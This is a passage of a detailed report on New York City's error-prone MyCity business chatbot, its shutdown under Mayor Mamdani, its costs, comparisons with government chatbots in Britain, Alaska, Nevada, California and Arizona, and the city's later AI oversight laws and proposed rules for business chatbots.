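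Many of the worst answers claimed that no rule existed, which no single page could confirm. To confirm the chatbot's claim that no rule required restaurants to take cash, an owner would have had to look through the city's rules, the search the chatbot was meant to replace. Links were often missing or, as with the answer on tips, irrelevant. Rigie told Allen that if he had to go back to his lawyers to find out whether an answer was correct, "it defeats the purpose".

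The warning was also the same for every answer, so users could not tell from it which answers might be wrong and would have had to check them all. Few people would keep that up. If 95 percent of answers were accurate, as OTI maintained, and errors occurred at random, a user who checked ten answers would have about a 60 percent chance of finding no errors (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). That user might sensibly stop checking, and then trust a wrong answer about whether a landlord can lock out a tenant. Even at the auditors' lowest rate of 84.8 percent, about one in five users who checked ten answers would find no errors.

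The experiments with deliberately added errors suggest that users who skip the check will not reliably notice mistakes on their own. People may be even more trusting on a city website.

The warning not to use the chatbot's answers as legal advice also conflicted with the city's advertising. The NYC Mayor's Office had promised owners "trusted information" on matters such as complying with regulations. Whether a shop must take cash and whether a boss can share in the tips are both legal questions, so an owner who obeyed the warning could not have used the chatbot for much of what the city had built it to do.

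By January 2026, the city required users to accept the chatbot's limitations, which made the notice impossible to miss. This probably changed behavior less than it appears to, because people are used to clicking through such screens. By then, the notice cautioned that responses "may occasionally produce inaccurate or incomplete content", according to The Markup. "Occasionally" was a mild word, since the tool had failed to answer accurately between 7 and 15 percent of the time in August 2025, by the auditors' figures.

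The disclaimers still had some value. Some owners surely read them and called a lawyer, and a chatbot that makes errors is better with a warning than without one. But with the warning, an agency that had lawyers on staff left the checking to shopkeepers who had come to the site because they had no lawyers.

### Mamdani's decision

The decision to close the chatbot began with the 2024 press reports. Pekec, Mamdani's spokesperson, said a member of his transition team had seen the coverage by The Markup and THE CITY and presented the chatbot to him as a possible budget cut. She did not mention the Comptroller's audit, which had come out two days before Mamdani took office.

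The auditors recommended that OTI review whether to continue, change or end MyCity as a whole, and that it red-team the chatbot, but they did not ask for the chatbot to be closed. On 19 December 2025, less than six weeks before Mamdani announced the shutdown, OTI rejected both recommendations, though it said it would welcome a review of MyCity against the new administration's priorities. It described the chatbot as "governed, monitored, and continuously improved" and said more work on reliability and accuracy was in progress.

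At the press conference on 28 January 2026, Mamdani said that Adams had handed him "a poisoned chalice". He planned to raise taxes on the wealthy and corporations, and to look "under the hood" of the budget for savings. He gave the chatbot as his example of a saving.

Mamdani complained that the chatbot did not work and was a waste of money. "Functionally unusable" is an exaggeration if it means that the chatbot could not answer questions, since even by the auditors' lowest figure it answered more than four in five accurately. The phrase is easier to defend as a judgment on a source of legal information, because a business owner who cannot tell the good answers from the bad has to check them all.

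Mamdani said that the saving could not "bridge this kind of a gap" in the budget, but called it "an indication of the ways in which money has been spent" without an honest account of what programs cost. It was an odd example, because the NYC Mayor's Office attributed the gap mainly to Adams's habit of budgeting too little for essential services such as rental assistance, shelters and special education. With the chatbot, the city had instead spent a small amount of money on something that worked badly. The chatbot was also easy to explain and already notorious, and few people would miss it.

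Pekec had no date for the closure when she confirmed it, but the chatbot closed within a week. By 4 February visitors to its page found only a short notice, which VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* (2026) reproduced. The notice began "The Chatbot beta test has ended" and directed people to NYC.gov. It did not mention any errors, give any test results or advise people who had acted on an answer, such as any business refusing cash because the chatbot said it could, to check it again.

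The notice called NYC.gov "the primary online portal for residents, businesses, and visitors", the role Adams had wanted for MyCity. New Yorkers with a question again had to search the city's older website or call 311.

### What it cost

The two public figures for the chatbot's cost may cover different things. Press reports put the cost of building its foundations at nearly $600,000. That figure dates from April 2024, so it includes at most the first months. Mamdani said the chatbot "was costing" around half a million dollars.

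He did not say whether that was per year. "Was costing" suggests a continuing expense, which a mayor looking for savings would naturally quote. But The Markup observed that his figure was close to the reported cost of building the chatbot, so he or his staff may have been recalling the earlier press reports. The city had already spent that money and could not recover it by shutting the chatbot down.

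Some costs continued. Fraser told the Council in September 2024 that OTI's own staff maintained the chatbot and that the city paid for the vendor's licenses, according to citymeetings.nyc. He added that the city might change partners to save money but would keep the chatbot going. Development also continued, and by December 2025 OTI counted 53 "sprints", or short cycles of planned work, on the part of MyCity that included the chatbot, the business site and their shared services. The chatbot's full cost was therefore probably higher than the $600,000 for its foundations, but the city has not published the staff and contractor hours needed to work out how much higher.

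The budget gap was $12 billion over fiscal years 2026 and 2027, so a saving of half a million dollars would have covered about 0.004 percent of it. If the half million was an annual cost, shutting down the chatbot at the start of February 2026 would have saved about $708,000 over the 17 months to the end of fiscal 2027 on 30 June 2027, or 0.006 percent of the gap.

The chatbot's cost is less trivial relative to MyCity's budget, which OTI told the Council was $14 million for fiscal 2025 and $5.7 million for fiscal 2026, according to citymeetings.nyc's *MyCity portal funding for fiscal years 2025 and 2026* (2025). Half a million dollars a year would be about 9 percent of the 2026 figure, if it came out of that budget. But OTI was also asking for about $81 million more for MyCity, roughly 160 times what Mamdani said the chatbot cost, so that request was the more obvious place to look for serious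 savings.

The cost per question is a better measure of whether the chatbot was good value. The estimates below assume that the chatbot ran for 29 months, from September 2023 to January 2026. They also assume that the 19,000 people who had used it by September 2024 asked one question each, and that from October 2024 it received 1,100 questions a month, the average for July and August 2025. That gives 36,600 questions in total.

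| Assumed cost | Questions | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 to build, and nothing to run | 36,600 | $16 |
| $500,000 a year to run, leaving out construction | 13,200 a year | $38 |
| $600,000 to build and $500,000 a year to run | 36,600 | $49 |

The first year is the weakest part of this calculation. If those early users asked three questions each, the total rises to 74,600 questions, and the first and third estimates fall to about $8 and $24. The second estimate doesn't change because it uses only the 2025 rate. The true figure could also fall outside the table's range, since Mamdani's half million dollars may not have been an annual cost and the real running costs may have been much lower or higher.

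Even $8 is a lot for an automated answer that the user was supposed to check. The price was high mainly because so few people used the MyCity chatbot. At the volume of the youth department's chatbot, about 2,100 requests a day, $500,000 a year would have come to 65 cents a question. Most of the cost was probably fixed, so Fraser's hope of moving 311 requests to the MyCity chatbot made financial sense in principle, although more use would also have produced more wrong answers.

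The city does not appear to have published how much the closure saved. The savings would include any license fees the city stopped paying, but its master agreement with Microsoft was not public, and dropping one small tool may not have reduced the bill much. Staff time counts as a saving only if OTI moved people to other work or spent less on contractors. VICE considered the closure a public service even if it saved nothing. That is a better argument for the closure than the budget was, provided that the business owners who had been asking about 35 questions a day could find answers elsewhere.

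## Whether the chatbot could have been repaired

The British government began building a chatbot in the same year as New York, using the same generation of language model, and encountered many of the same faults. It tested and rebuilt the tool for more than two and a half years before offering it to everyone with its app. The rebuilt chatbot is much better than the first version, but about one answer in ten is still wrong or incomplete. Courts and local agencies in the United States have had more mixed results.

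### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other national services using the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built a prototype in July 2023 on GPT-3.5, the model that the MyCity chatbot also used at first. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that civil servants tried to make the prototype fail, a dozen users tried it out, and GDS then invited 1,000 more.

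Nearly 70 percent of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses from GDS's chatbot useful. But experts who checked a sample of answers found them less accurate than a government website required, and found a few hallucinations. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS kept the chatbot closed to the general public and continued to develop it.

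The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two larger pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and reviewers scored 1,084 of the answers. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the government's phone app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76 percent on the earliest benchmark to 90 percent. GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, so many of the "inaccurate" answers were correct but incomplete.

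The chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79 percent of those questions got an accurate reply (0.88 × 0.90).

GDS's 90 percent accuracy rate is within the range that the New York City Comptroller's auditors calculated for the MyCity chatbot. The two figures are not directly comparable, because GDS used subject experts and a stricter definition, while the auditors had to rely on OTI's judgments. Still, New York could have spent years repairing the chatbot and ended up with an overall accuracy rate that looked much the same. The benefit would have been knowing what the rate meant and which answers were failing.

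The Government Digital Service changed far more than the model in GOV.UK Chat, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The system filters out old pages before it searches, and it ranks passages by how current and authoritative they are as well as by how closely they resemble the question. It also sorts messages by type, so that it handles a request for advice differently from a factual question. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot can give a partial answer, and if a question is ambiguous, it can ask the user to clarify. These changes are aimed at the kind of mistake behind the MyCity chatbot's answer on tips, where the chatbot treated a page on a related subject as if it answered the question.

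GDS also decided against fixes for particular questions, reasoning that an improvement had to work across the whole site. New York's team, by contrast, had started from the wrong chatbot answers described in a press report.

The chatbot became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) announced it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those people were a small share of the app's 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

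Outside testers soon found serious errors. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people who often cannot afford advice, put common tax questions to the chatbot that May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about bank interest and a bad one that said giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax. British law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a large sum.

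Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, the chatbot began with a confident no. Repayment depends on total income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a few thousand pounds from savings or a part-time job could change the answer. Further down, the reply suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a user might have stopped reading by then. LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90 percent, but acknowledged that its sample was small.

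By August 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) was working on helping people with little experience of AI ask their first question, according to its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS also planned to start testing ways to bring GOV.UK Chat to the GOV.UK website later that year.

### Court chatbots in Alaska and Nevada

Alaska's courts chose a much narrower subject for their chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Its developers expected the project to take three months, but it took well over fifteen, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

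Hallucinations were one reason for the delay. The developers had instructed AVA to use only the court's own material, but when they asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, though the state has no law school. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, said a chatbot like this needed to be "100% accurate" because people acting on a wrong answer could suffer real harm, and that this was very difficult to achieve with the technology.

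The team wrote 91 test questions, put each one to AVA and reviewed the reply for accuracy and clarity. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, says the developer used the reviews to refine the answers over several rounds. But people had to check every reply, and the full set took too long, so the team cut it to 15 questions by the podcast's count, or 16 by NBC's.

A list this short reveals little about unknown errors. If the 16 questions were a random sample and AVA got them all right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 17 percent. With 91 questions, that limit would be about 3 percent. The team chose its questions deliberately, including some that AVA had got wrong before, so the short list is better than a random one for spotting old mistakes.

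AVA opened in January 2026 and was still available in May on the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page. The court does not appear to have published an accuracy rate. In its list of common questions, the court tells users that AVA cannot give legal advice and that they should check each answer against the linked pages. The court also keeps transcripts and says it may let outside organizations audit them. Marz originally wanted AVA to do what the court's human helpers do, but gave up that goal because too many answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

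Nevada's courts have already had such an audit of their chatbot, which helps people without lawyers in family and probate cases (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026, *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*). The auditors rated answers from 1,462 real sessions on a five-point scale, according to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026). They found about 46 percent helpful and actionable, meaning correct and with a next step the person could take, and 1 percent harmful, meaning wrong or misleading in a way that could hurt someone who followed it.

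This is more useful to a public agency than a single accuracy rate, because it separates unhelpful answers from dangerous ones. The MyCity chatbot received 1,100 questions a month in the summer of 2025, so a harm rate of 1 percent would mean about 11 harmful answers a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people the other answers help and what those people would have done without the chatbot.

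### Cal Fire and Maricopa County

California's fire protection agency, Cal Fire, launched its chatbot in May 2025. *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (Governor of California, 2025) promised reliable answers and "near-real-time emergency information". An agency spokesperson said he and a team of about four had tested the chatbot beforehand with questions they expected from the public.

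Reporters tested the chatbot that June for The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). When they asked about a fire in San Bernardino County, it said the fire was 50 percent contained. That figure was six days old, and the correct one was 85 percent. The chatbot listed supplies for an "evacuation kit" but not for a "go bag", and it could not provide information about evacuation orders. The Markup treated the containment figure as out of date rather than incorrect, but that distinction would matter little to someone deciding whether to leave home.

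Cal Fire said it was reviewing users' questions to fix the chatbot's answers, but it apparently has not published an accuracy rate. The chatbot was still running in August 2026, when Cal Fire told people in a post to get evacuation orders from their county sheriff and local emergency agencies. That advice is sensible, but it means the agency handled one of the chatbot's most important gaps by sending people elsewhere.

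Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, prepared more thoroughly. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the county tested 11,000 prompts before opening its chatbot, Mari, in June 2026. By the end of August, people had asked Mari more than 12,000 questions, or at least 130 a day. That was nearly four times the MyCity chatbot's rate, though the county has about half New York's population. About 14 percent of the questions were about property taxes and nearly 8 percent were about pet adoption.

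Mari does not give legal advice, and it uses more predictable software for some tasks. If someone asks for the nearest county office, a mapping program calculates the distance instead of the language model. The county's figures show that people use the chatbot and that staff tested it heavily, but not what share of the test answers were right.

### How much a newer model would have helped

Language models have improved a great deal since New York and London started with GPT-3.5. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that Beagle+, a legal information chatbot in British Columbia, went from 70 to 90 percent accuracy with a move to GPT-4o. Legal experts also reviewed more than 5,300 of its conversations, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement. OTI also moved the MyCity chatbot to GPT-4o, but it still made errors.

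The largest recent test of language models on questions people ask government is British. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating the style of real questions on internet forums. They then tested 11 models on up to 7,355 of the questions. The models answered from their training, without access to the pages.

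Another model split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the official answer. The score combines precision, the share of claims that the official answer supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the official answer, up to a maximum of 1:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the official answer contains six facts and a model makes eight claims, six of which are supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is about 0.86. The table shows scores multiplied by 100.

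| Model | Average score | Median score | Questions not answered | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 87.3 | 92.3 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 | 92.3 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 89.7 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 81.0 | 95.6 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 78.6 | 92.7 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The medians are well above the averages because most answers were very good and a minority were very bad. The models almost never declined to answer, so users had no warning when an answer was bad. Majithia and colleagues consider this unpredictability a serious obstacle to trusting such tools.

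ChatGPT 5.2 scored only 2.4 points higher on average than ChatGPT 4o, the model family behind the MyCity chatbot in its last year and a half. Each model answered 500 questions, so a gap that small could be due to chance. The scoring was also rather forgiving. Claude had the highest average even though its replies contained far more claims than the official answers, which suggests that the judging model accepted many repeated or loosely related claims. Stronger models have come out since the test, so its scores probably understate the performance a city could get in December 2026.

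Some of New York's problems would remain with any model. Cal Fire's chatbot gave an old containment figure because its information was out of date, and better writing would not have corrected it.

A strong model has probably learned from its training that New York employers may not take workers' tips, even if the supplied pages omit the rule. But the usual way to prevent hallucinations is to tell the model to use only those pages. If the city relaxed that instruction, the chatbot might get tips right but give last year's minimum wage from its training data. Adding a page on tips would be more reliable.

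That requires someone to be responsible for the page. The state enforces the law on tips, the city's consumer agency the law on cash, and a federal agency the rule on funeral prices. None of them has much reason to write for a city chatbot, and if two agencies' pages disagree, a model cannot determine which is correct. When the consumer agency changed its reading of the cash law in May 2026, someone would have had to find and correct every older page the chatbot might use.

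### The designs New York could have chosen

Switching to a newer model is the easiest repair and the least disruptive for users. They might wait longer, since GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer and GDS found that the newest models were slower. The model itself would be almost free. AVA's developer told NBC that 20 questions cost about 11 cents under one setup, and at that price a year of the MyCity chatbot's questions would cost roughly $73. Nearly all the expense of a good chatbot is paying the people who prepare the pages and check the answers, and who have to recheck the answers whenever the model changes.

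The city could also have limited the chatbot to material that lawyers had approved, though users would then have had fewer subjects to ask about. Restricting the sources is not enough by itself, since AVA's sources were restricted and it still made up a law school. Having staff write the answers in advance, as the city's youth department does, removes the risk that the chatbot will make something up. That department's chatbot is heavily used, which is good evidence that people want such a tool, but not that it always picks the right answer.

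A rule against answering legal questions is hard to apply in practice. GOV.UK Chat, AVA and Mari all decline to give legal or other advice, yet GOV.UK Chat still told LITRG that a gift would bring no tax. A blanket refusal would have protected workers and tenants, but it would also have denied New York's business owners the help the city had promised them. Their questions about tips, cash and schedules were much of the reason to have a chatbot. A better version would recognize questions on a list of dangerous subjects and show a fixed answer, written by a lawyer, for each subject.

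Some questions need a person to answer them. GDS found that users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. It plans to let its chatbot hand users over to government departments, but had not built this by March 2026. A handover makes the user wait and perhaps explain the problem twice, and it helps only if the person who takes over knows the answer. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (2026), Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, describes calling 311 about a city identity card. The agent was patient and quickly found a Mandarin interpreter, but 311 had no category for the request and could only forward it as feedback, with a reply due in 14 business days. Tang wants New York to use AI to connect residents with the city worker responsible for their problem.

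The city could also have given the chatbot to 311 agents instead of the public. Callers would still have waited on hold, but agents who used the tool every day would have learned where it went wrong and could have checked doubtful answers. Maricopa County has a separate chatbot for its employees, though no published results show how accurate it is.

Experience in Britain suggests that staff use is a safeguard only if someone checks the output. The Home Office uses AI tools to summarize asylum cases and search its policies. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, found that subject experts had checked 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. There was no quality check on the text from the policy search tool. Asylum decisions matter much more than most calls to 311, but busy 311 agents would face the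 same pressure to accept whatever was on the screen.

New Yorkers now have ordinary search, which takes time and requires them to know roughly what to look for. It also no longer keeps them away from AI. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes an example from Britain's business department in which someone searched Google for the cost of setting up a charity, and an AI summary above the results gave £40 by post or £13 online. The department put the real cost of incorporating at £124 or £100. Britain's Government Digital Service cites a survey in which three-quarters of British adults online said they read such summaries at least sometimes.

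### Repair or closure

The best argument for repairing the chatbot is that a business owner with a question late at night will probably ask some AI system, and the city can correct only its own. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat does better on government questions than the widely used commercial assistants, although it has not published the scores. A city chatbot can also help people who would struggle with a page of legal English. Nevada's chatbot works in more than 50 languages, according to Herndon (2025) in *Technology and Justice*, and Cal Fire's works in 70. The answers may not be equally good in every language, but telephone interpreters can make mistakes too.

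The first argument for closing the chatbot is that its errors could harm tenants and waiters, who had no say in an owner's decision to use it and accept the occasional error. The errors also carried the city's name, and GDS's early users showed how readily people trust a government brand. The same official information was available on NYC.gov, and 311 took calls at any hour. Few people used the chatbot, so closing it caused little inconvenience, and it stopped the wrong answers immediately. A repair might have taken much longer, since Alaska needed more than a year to prepare a chatbot on one area of law.

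The evidence from Britain suggests that New York should have taken the chatbot offline in the spring of 2024 and rebuilt it with invited users. GDS did roughly that with the same generation of model and now has a working service. By January 2026, closure was the better choice. The chatbot had been public for more than two years, and OTI had just rejected the auditors' call for red-teaming. Because OTI believed the chatbot was already 95 to 99 percent accurate, it was unlikely to do the slow work that Alaska and Britain found necessary.

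Closing the chatbot did not rule out building a better one. Keith Porcaro, who led the Nevada audit, told Duke Law that the choice was not "AI or nothing" and that a chatbot should be judged against the other ways of helping people. GDS said in 2024 that it had not directly compared its chatbot with ordinary search, and the American agencies do not appear to have published such a comparison either. New York could run one fairly cheaply by giving a few hundred business owners the same questions about tips, cash and vouchers, letting half use a trial chatbot and half use NYC.gov, and counting how many in each group got the law right.

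## How New York City has governed AI since the shutdown

The MyCity chatbot was one of 86 algorithmic tools that city agencies reported using in 2025, and most of the others appear to have stayed in use under Mamdani. Since shutting down the chatbot, the city has expanded some of its AI tools, paused AI for younger schoolchildren and proposed rules for the chatbots that businesses use. It has been slower to set up oversight of its own systems. A law the City Council passed in November 2025 requires a new office to assess them, but the office missed its June 2026 deadline.

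### The tools still in use

In July 2026 City & State reported that the Department of Transportation was expanding a pilot of AI-powered sensors that analyze street traffic. The Department of Environmental Protection had acquired tools that help verify photos and videos of idling cars and look for noisy mufflers in street camera footage. The police were still using facial recognition and ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire.

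Residents also still encounter AI when they contact 311. Since December 2025, the 311 app has let people upload a photo of a problem, and Microsoft's software suggests which type of complaint to file. A mistake here is much less dangerous than a wrong answer about evictions, because users can check the suggestions against what they photographed.

The public school system has a chatbot called Eureka! for technical support. It works from prewritten scripts for four common requests, such as resetting a password, and callers can ask for a person at any time. According to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation, it receives about 1,500 calls and 300 online requests a day, and handles about 30 percent of the calls and 10 percent of the online requests without a human agent. Those roughly 480 requests a day are many times the MyCity chatbot's traffic. A caller can easily tell whether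 a new password works, but the figures don't show how many people got what they needed.

City employees use AI for office work too. Four mayoral offices reported using ChatGPT in 2025 for tasks such as editing public emails and suggesting job interview questions. OTI tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant that summer with 50 trial licenses, and testers used it for tasks including legal analysis of proposed legislation. Unlike the MyCity chatbot's design, these uses allow an employee to correct a bad draft before anyone acts on it, but only if the employee notices the mistake.

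### The yearly list of tools

The public knows about these tools mainly because of Local Law 35. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) explains that the law requires agencies to disclose each year which tools based on machine learning or similar methods play a part in their decisions about the public. OTI compiles the reports. Its guidance includes chatbots that answer residents' questions, since information given to the public can affect people's rights and access to services.

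The list grew from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022 to 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025. Some of that growth probably comes from better reporting. The total is also a poor measure of risk, because it counts Adobe Photoshop and automatic video captions the same as a model that ranks child welfare investigations by the likelihood of severe harm.

The list's entry for the MyCity chatbot classifies it as "fully autonomous", names its vendors and language model, and notes that the city decommissioned it in February 2026, but doesn't mention its wrong answers. The reporting form has 18 items, including how often an agency uses a tool, whom it affects and whether it handles personal data, but none covers the tool's accuracy or whether anyone tested it.

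The list also depends on agencies to describe their own tools. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli criticized this in a follow-up audit published on 27 August 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that he found the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for complaints about the tools, and that some risk assessments were voluntary.

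OTI had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations DiNapoli's office made in 2023. Smart Cities Dive lists requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias among the unfinished work. An OTI spokesperson responded that the agency was reviewing the findings and that its March report had documented a record number of tools. The longer list is progress on disclosure, but it may still be incomplete, and it doesn't show that anyone has checked the tools on it. The audit described the situation in April, three months after Mamdani took office, so it mostly reflects conditions under Adams.

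### The Public Interest Technology Crew

On 13 July 2026 Mamdani announced the Public Interest Technology Crew, or PIT Crew. The city is hiring technologists so it can build more of its own tools and rely less on outside vendors. The crew's first task was an online portal for complaints about companies that make subscriptions hard to cancel, according to ABC7 New York's *Mamdani forms Public Interest Technology crews to improve government efficiency and affordability* (2026). The mayor's new budget included part of the funding.

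This addresses the main complaint about MyCity's development, which was the city's reliance on contractors. It is less clear that it addresses what went wrong with the chatbot, because OTI's own staff maintained it and employees can launch an untested tool as easily as contractors can. In-house developers would at least know how the system worked and could change it without negotiating with a vendor.

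### The GUARD Act

The City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure) on 25 November 2025. The act consists of three bills (New York City Council, 2025). The first creates an independent Office of Algorithmic Accountability to audit and monitor agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public. The second requires citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The third requires the office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before deployment. CDO Magazine (2025) reports that the office must also keep monitoring tools after agencies start using them.

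The city had tried to oversee its algorithms before. A task force that Mayor Bill de Blasio launched in 2018 took almost a year to hold its first public meeting, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The task force led to the appointment of an algorithms officer, but Adams's administration cut the position in 2022 and gave its responsibilities to OTI, so the agency that built the chatbot was also in charge of overseeing the city's use of AI.

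Adams's AI Action Plan, which he announced at the same event as the chatbot, relied on voluntary guidance. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who sponsored two of the GUARD bills, called the plan "words on a page". OTI objected that it had convened experts, published preliminary guidance and held public listening sessions. Those steps may have helped agencies that wanted to be careful, but voluntary guidance would not have kept the chatbot offline.

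The new law also has critics. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Council that it did not specify standards for using AI or criteria for audits. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, asked whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough to let them experiment with low-risk tools. The office, which does not exist yet, could address both concerns by publishing firm criteria for high-risk tools and a quick procedure for the rest.

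The law required the city to create the office by June 2026, and the budget passed that summer included $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City Hall said the work was moving ahead, but it had announced nothing more by the end of August. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced the office's opening, and the office seems to have done no public work.

Six people could do useful reviews if they chose carefully which tools to assess. If they did nothing but assess all 86 tools on the 2025 list once a year, each person would have about 14 tools and a little over three weeks per tool. If the number of tools rose another 56 percent, as it did in 2025, they would have about two weeks per tool. They also have to write standards and investigate complaints, so they would probably need to spend very little time on low-risk tools such as video captioning.

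### Which duties would have caught the errors

The table considers what each of these duties would have done if it had fully applied before the chatbot went online in September 2023.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly list of tools, under Local Law 35 | In force, as it was in 2023 | None, because agencies report tools already in use |
| Assessment before deployment, under the GUARD Act | No sign of a working office | Would probably have found the errors if reviewers asked about the law |
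| Citywide standards, under the GUARD Act | Apparently not issued | Depends on whether they cover wrong answers |
| Public complaints, under the GUARD Act | Apparently not available | None, because complaints require users |
| Approval requirements, unfinished according to the State Comptroller | Incomplete as of April 2026 | Could have stopped the launch if approval required a legal review |

An assessment before deployment is the most promising measure, and it could have been simple. Suppose the chatbot tended to get one in five questions about wages, evictions and discrimination wrong. A lawyer who asked it 20 such questions would have had only about a 1 percent chance (0.8²⁰) of getting 20 correct answers.

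But the Council's summary of the standards doesn't mention accuracy. A reviewer testing for fairness might approve a chatbot that wrongly told people bosses could take workers' tips, as long as it gave English and Spanish speakers the same answer. "Independent evaluation" could include accuracy if the office defines it that way. The office would also have to reassess a tool after major changes.

Reviewers would also need the authority to delay a launch. Farmer raised this when he asked whether City Hall would empower the office and include it in approval decisions. In 2023, OTI had a public event planned and a mayor eager for results, so an office that could only give advice might have found the errors and still been unable to stop the launch.

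### The proposed rule for businesses' chatbots

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces the cash rule, proposed a rule for automated customer service on 20 October 2026, more than eight months after the MyCity chatbot went offline. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that businesses would have to disclose that a system is automated, let customers talk to a person instead, and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". They would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to useless menus or giving them irrelevant or incorrect information.

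The rule would apply to any company doing business in New York City, wherever it is based, if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. It would cover phone menus as well as chatbots, and businesses would have to make the disclosure at the start, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Failing to make the disclosure would be a deceptive trade practice under the city's Consumer Protection Law.

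The penalty would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The effect depends heavily on whether a faulty chatbot counts as one violation or each wrong answer counts separately. A single $525 penalty is trivial for a large company, but if each answer counted, a chatbot that gave 55 faulty answers in a month, as the MyCity chatbot would have at OTI's lowest accuracy rate, could cost its owner about $187,000.

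It is also unclear from Sundaram's description whether a single wrong answer would breach the duty on incorrect information, or only repeated failures would. The first reading would make almost any chatbot based on a language model risky to use. The second is more practical, but it might not help a customer who lost money because of one wrong answer.

#### Supporters and businesses

Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, argued that companies had "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI would probably make this worse. He wants other cities and states to copy the rule. The headline of Gold (2026), *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, refers to the frustration the city hopes to relieve, that of customers going around in circles without reaching anyone who can help.

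The administration called the proposal the first of its kind in the country, but California will give customers a right to a human agent from 1 January 2027. Companies there will have to provide one within 15 minutes of a request or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). New York's proposal may still be unusual in addressing wrong answers as well as access to a person.

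No major business group appears to have published a position on the proposal. Law firms have mostly explained it and told their corporate clients to prepare. *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) summarizes one lawyer's account of what businesses would have to do. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) recommends that companies inventory their chatbots and submit comments before the city settles the text. It describes the department under Levine as increasingly aggressive and as taking a broad view of its jurisdiction.

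Businesses could object to the cost. A bank can transfer customers to a call center, but a small shop may use an automated phone line because nobody is free to answer. The shop could perhaps meet the duty by offering to call back, as California allows, if New York's final rule permits it. Without that option, some small firms might stop offering automated help at night, even though customers with simple questions would find it useful.

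Enforcement is also uncertain. The same department already enforces a New York City law on automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit because of problems with handling complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The audit predates Levine's leadership, and Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff. Customers will also usually know when a chatbot has failed to help them, whereas rejected job applicants may not know that an employer used an algorithm. The department should therefore get more usable complaints this time, except about wrong answers that customers believe.

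#### When it could take effect

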